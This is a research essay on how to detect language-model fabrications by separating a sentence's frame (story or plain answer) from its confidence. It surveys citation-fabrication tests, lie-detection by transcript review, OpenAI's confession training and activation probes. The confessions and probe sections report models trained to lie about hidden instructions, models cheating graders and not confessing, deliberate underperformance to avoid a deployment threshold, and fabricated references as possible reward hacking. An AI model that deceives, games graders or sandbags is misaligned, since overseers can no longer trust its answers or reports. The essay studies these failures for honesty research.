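Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, asked three free models which article of a data protection law governs a given matter. The models could also reply that no such article existed or that they were unsure. They named the right article at least 94 per cent of the time on direct questions about the European Union's GDPR, but only 7 to 40 per cent of the time on questions about Saudi Arabia's law. Across the test, they produced 90 fabricated citations, with an average stated confidence of 0.91. A filter that blocked answers with a stated confidence below 0.8 would have stopped about eight of them.

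Usage limits cut the test to 372 of the 720 planned replies. On Saudi questions that had an answer, 40 per cent of the wrong citations were within three articles of the right one. These near misses look more like misremembering than invention, but either would mislead a reader.

*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports that models from four families stated higher confidence in fabrications than in correct answers, with AUROCs of 0.28 to 0.36. If this pattern were consistent, inverting the signal would give AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.72. But Alrajeh's models were on average slightly more confident when they were right (0.95) than when they were wrong (0.84), so nobody could safely invert the signal without testing the particular model and task.

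Fabricated references remain common. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), 35.3 per cent of the replies from five models released in 2026 contained at least one. Software can check references by looking them up, which is more reliable than any estimate of confidence. A classifier described in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) used only the text of each reference, without consulting a database, and reached an AUROC of 0.83 on models it had not been trained on.

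All of this assumes that the user wants facts and will read the sentence as a statement of fact. Obeso and colleagues' procedure would label Inspector Morel a hallucination because a web search would find no such person, but that label would be a mistake if the user had asked for a story.

A truth detector could raise many false alarms in a general-purpose assistant. Suppose the assistant writes 1,000 confident-sounding sentences, 900 in factual answers and 100 in stories. If 45 of the factual sentences are invented and 80 of the story sentences are untrue, a flawless detector would flag 125 sentences, but only 36 per cent of the flags would point to a fault. At the reference desk, every flag would point to a fault because the assistant would give only factual answers.

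### Adding the frame

A two-part signal would report each sentence's frame, such as a plain answer or a story, and the model's confidence within that frame. That confidence is the probability that the sentence is true or, for a story, that it is true in the story.

| Sentence | Frame | Confidence within the frame | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morel lived above a bakery. | Story | 1.00 | Follow the plot |
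| The Seine flows through Paris. | Story | 1.00 | Follow the plot, and check the geography elsewhere |
| The bridge opened in 1931. | Plain answer | 0.60 | Treat the date as a guess |
| Hallberg describes the opening. | Plain answer | 0.01 | Ignore the reference unless it turns up in a catalogue |

The signal now separates Morel from the citation. The second number is also useful inside the story. If the baker tells Morel that he was at home all night, and the plot suggests the baker is lying, the claim might get 0.1.

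The frame has to attach to sentences, not whole documents, because a story can contain genuine assertions, as Searle thought of Tolstoy's remark about families. It can also be uncertain. Let g be the probability that the model is putting a sentence forward as true, and c the probability that the sentence is true if so. The chance that the model is putting forward a falsehood is then

g × (1 − c)

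With c = 0.01 for both, this comes to about 0.02 for the line about Morel, where g = 0.02, and about 0.97 for the citation, where g = 0.98.

The number g can be calibrated like any other probability, so that nine in ten sentences with g = 0.9 are assertions. A calibrated probability can therefore mark the boundary between simulation and assertion, provided it is about force, that is, whether the sentence is an assertion. The difficulty is deciding which sentences count as assertions. A sensible standard is what the user could reasonably take the sentence to be, which is roughly how Anthropic's rules separate sincere from performative assertions.

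### Languages that mark the source of a claim

Some human languages require speakers to mark the source of a claim and not just its likelihood. Evidentials are words or endings that show, for example, whether the speaker saw something, inferred it or heard about it. *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish* (Karakaş and Şimşek, 2026) studies two Turkish past-tense endings, -DI and -mIş, which change form to suit the word they attach to. *Ahmet Ali'yi gördü* ("Ahmet saw Ali"), with -DI, traditionally suggests that the speaker witnessed the event. *Ahmet Ali'yi görmüş*, with -mIş, suggests that she inferred it or heard it from someone.

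The researchers asked 75 native speakers to complete sentences such as "According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water…" and "According to the lady next door, the water…". The speaker has only heard the news in both cases, but people used -DI in 48.5 per cent of completions after trustworthy sources and in 36.5 per cent after doubtful ones. The figures for -mIş were 23.1 and 33.9 per cent. The choice of ending therefore seems to express how committed the speaker is to the claim, as well as how they learned of it.

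An evidential, like the two-part signal, carries information that a probability leaves out, but it marks the source of a claim rather than its force. A speaker who uses -mIş is still telling her listener something, and a novelist can use either ending for events that never happened. Davidson's point that pretence can use any sign in the language applies here too.

Knowing the source of a claim would still be useful within a factual answer. A reader could treat "1931" differently depending on whether the model had found it in a document, inferred it, or produced it with no support. Current models probably could not mark this reliably. Karakaş and Şimşek tested ten models on a longer list of sentences. Gemma 3 27B shifted in the human direction, using -DI in 98.5 per cent of its usable completions after trusted sources and 88.9 per cent after doubtful ones. Orbita shifted the opposite way,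 and most of the rest showed no clear effect. Many of these models were small, but *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) also cites a large test by Ashkinaze and colleagues in which models were close to chance at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones.

### Labels

The simplest source of the frame signal is an explicit label. An app could let the user switch on a story mode, then display the label outside the text, where a character could not imitate it. The label would correctly mark Morel's bakery and any other fiction the user has knowingly requested.

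Developers could also train the model to label its own sentences. Guo and colleagues showed that reinforcement learning can teach a model to write an "uncertain" marker. A "story" marker might be easier to train in one respect, because developers know which prompts are requests for stories and wouldn't need to check any facts.

But that answer key covers only frames that someone has announced. Nobody asked for a story in the Canadian man's conversation, so a user-controlled switch would have stayed on "plain answer" throughout. A model trained on requests that clearly did or didn't ask for fiction might well have labelled its replies as plain answers too. Labels are therefore least reliable when a conversation drifts into fiction, which is when the user most needs them.

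### Asking whether the model stands by it

Another approach is to ask the model about a statement after making it. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues tried this in five situations where Claude models made false statements. In some, the researchers had trained the model to lie, for instance to deny that it was following a hidden instruction. They gave each model a transcript of its replies and asked whether the assistant had said anything factually inaccurate. The answers separated lies from honest replies with an average AUROC of 0.82. Training the models on examples of honesty and prompting them to be honest raised this to 0.88.

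Their question is about truth, so it would flag Morel's bakery as well as the citation. This follows from their definition of a lie as any statement the model believes is false, which includes answering "Toronto" when a user asks for an incorrect answer about the capital of France. A frame signal needs a different question, such as "Which of these sentences did the assistant put forward as true?"

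Quoting the transcript to a fresh copy of the model worked better than asking a follow-up question in the same conversation. A follow-up can become part of the scene, as the Canadian man's requests for a reality check apparently did, whereas a fresh copy receives the exchange as quoted text. The copy needs the whole transcript, because the sentence about the Seine doesn't show on its own that it is part of a story.

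Most of the models that Zheng and colleagues tested could tell reading aloud from asserting, which is some reason to think a fresh copy could answer the question about force. However, "Moore" appears in more than 89 per cent of the reasoning traces from the Qwen models and Claude Haiku, so these models may have succeeded largely because they recognized Moore's paradox, a famous puzzle. Transcripts of drifting conversations have no textbook answer that a model could recall.

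Training can also make a model stand by lines that began as part of a role, as character training did in Sturgeon and colleagues' challenge test. Such a model's statement that it stands by a claim may accurately reflect its commitment but still mislead the user about whether the claim is true.

### Confessions

*How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained a model to report on its own answers in a separate output called a confession. After the model answers, a system message asks for the confession. The model then lists the explicit and implicit instructions its answer should have satisfied, reports whether it met each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements. A second model scores the confession only for honesty. That score never affects the reward for the answer, so admitting a fault during training does not lower the model's reward.

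One of OpenAI's examples involves fiction. A user asks for a letter from a famous chef who is trying a new sport, with sentences that alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model writes the letter and adds "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the counts are wrong. In its confession, it reports that it described the sport as requested but didn't keep to the word counts. It doesn't list the invented chef as a failure, because the user hadn't asked for a real one.

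A confession could therefore treat the four sentences correctly. The request for a story doesn't require Morel to exist, but the question about the bridge implicitly requires any reference to be real, so the model would report a failure for the citation and none for the inspector. Such a report is closer to assertion than a probability is, at least on commitment accounts, because it concerns what the speaker has to answer for.

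OpenAI tested a version of GPT-5 Thinking in situations designed to provoke misconduct. On average, the model broke its instructions and did not confess in 4.4 per cent of cases. This is a percentage of all cases, including those where the model did nothing wrong, so the share of violations it failed to confess is higher. If it had misbehaved in 22 per cent of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess one violation in five.

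Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why they expect models to confess honestly even after cheating. If a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50 per cent chance of fooling the grader, cheating earns the higher expected reward. If it also has a 50 per cent chance of fooling the grader of its confession with a lie, it still does better to confess honestly whenever an admission would convince that grader more than half the time. Admissions are usually easy to check, since the model can point to the trick it used.

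An experiment with a deliberately weak grader supported this. The model learned to fool the grader about its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all of its violations. In a later analysis of a newer training run, Barak and colleagues found that training mainly affected cases where the model had misbehaved, making it more likely to report a definite failure and less likely to say it was unsure whether one had occurred. The exception was a test of deliberate underperformance, where the trained model seemed to do worse. It often admitted that it had given wrong answers, but not that it had done so to stay below a threshold above which it would not be deployed.

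The main threat to confessions is honest confusion, which OpenAI says accounts for almost all the missed violations. A model can't confess that a reference is invented if nothing in its activations indicates this, but Obeso and colleagues' probe suggests that something often does. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) sets out the hypothesis that training teaches models to fabricate references because graders seldom check them. This would also favour confessions. If models instead fabricate only because they can't recall the real reference, they may have less to confess.

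Confusion about the frame would be harder to fix, because a model that mistakes a plain question for part of a scene would list the scene's requirements and report that it had met them. Barak and colleagues also acknowledge that a confession may miss problems nobody thought to ask about.

Separate outputs don't always work, either. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues trained Claude models to have an "honest-only" mode, switched on by a special tag, that was supposed to tell the truth whatever the ordinary assistant had said. The models still sometimes lied in that mode, and the mode did no better than general honesty training. They were trained on example dialogues, whereas OpenAI trained with rewards, which may explain the different results.

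### A probe for the frame

A probe could use activations to detect whether the model is simulating or asserting, without asking it. Obeso and colleagues' probe could estimate confidence within a factual answer, but distinguishing simulation from assertion would require a separate probe.

Existing truth and deception probes are poor candidates for separating simulation from assertion. Truth probes track content, and Lampinen and colleagues found that the probes' readings can reverse during a conversation. Deception probes have not transferred reliably between models. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues fitted one on prompts that told Claude Haiku 3.5 to be honest or dishonest, then tested it on lies told in role-play. Its AUROC was 0.70, compared with the 0.96 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for Llama 3.3 70B. Reading only the last token of each reply raised the best result to 0.82.

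Researchers should train a frame probe on sentences that appear in both frames. They could place "The Seine flows through Paris" in many stories and many guidebooks, do the same with false sentences, and look for a direction that separates the stories from the guidebooks. Truth could not explain the separation, because each sentence would have the same content in both settings.

The probe could still be detecting style, since stories contain more dialogue and scenery than guidebooks do. The researchers would have to test it on flatly written stories and vivid news reports. They would also need conversations in which the frame changes without warning, labelled by people who judge how the user could reasonably have taken each reply. They should include lies told in ordinary conversation to check that the probe can distinguish acting from deceiving, which one built on Claude Opus 4.5's fraud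 feature would not.
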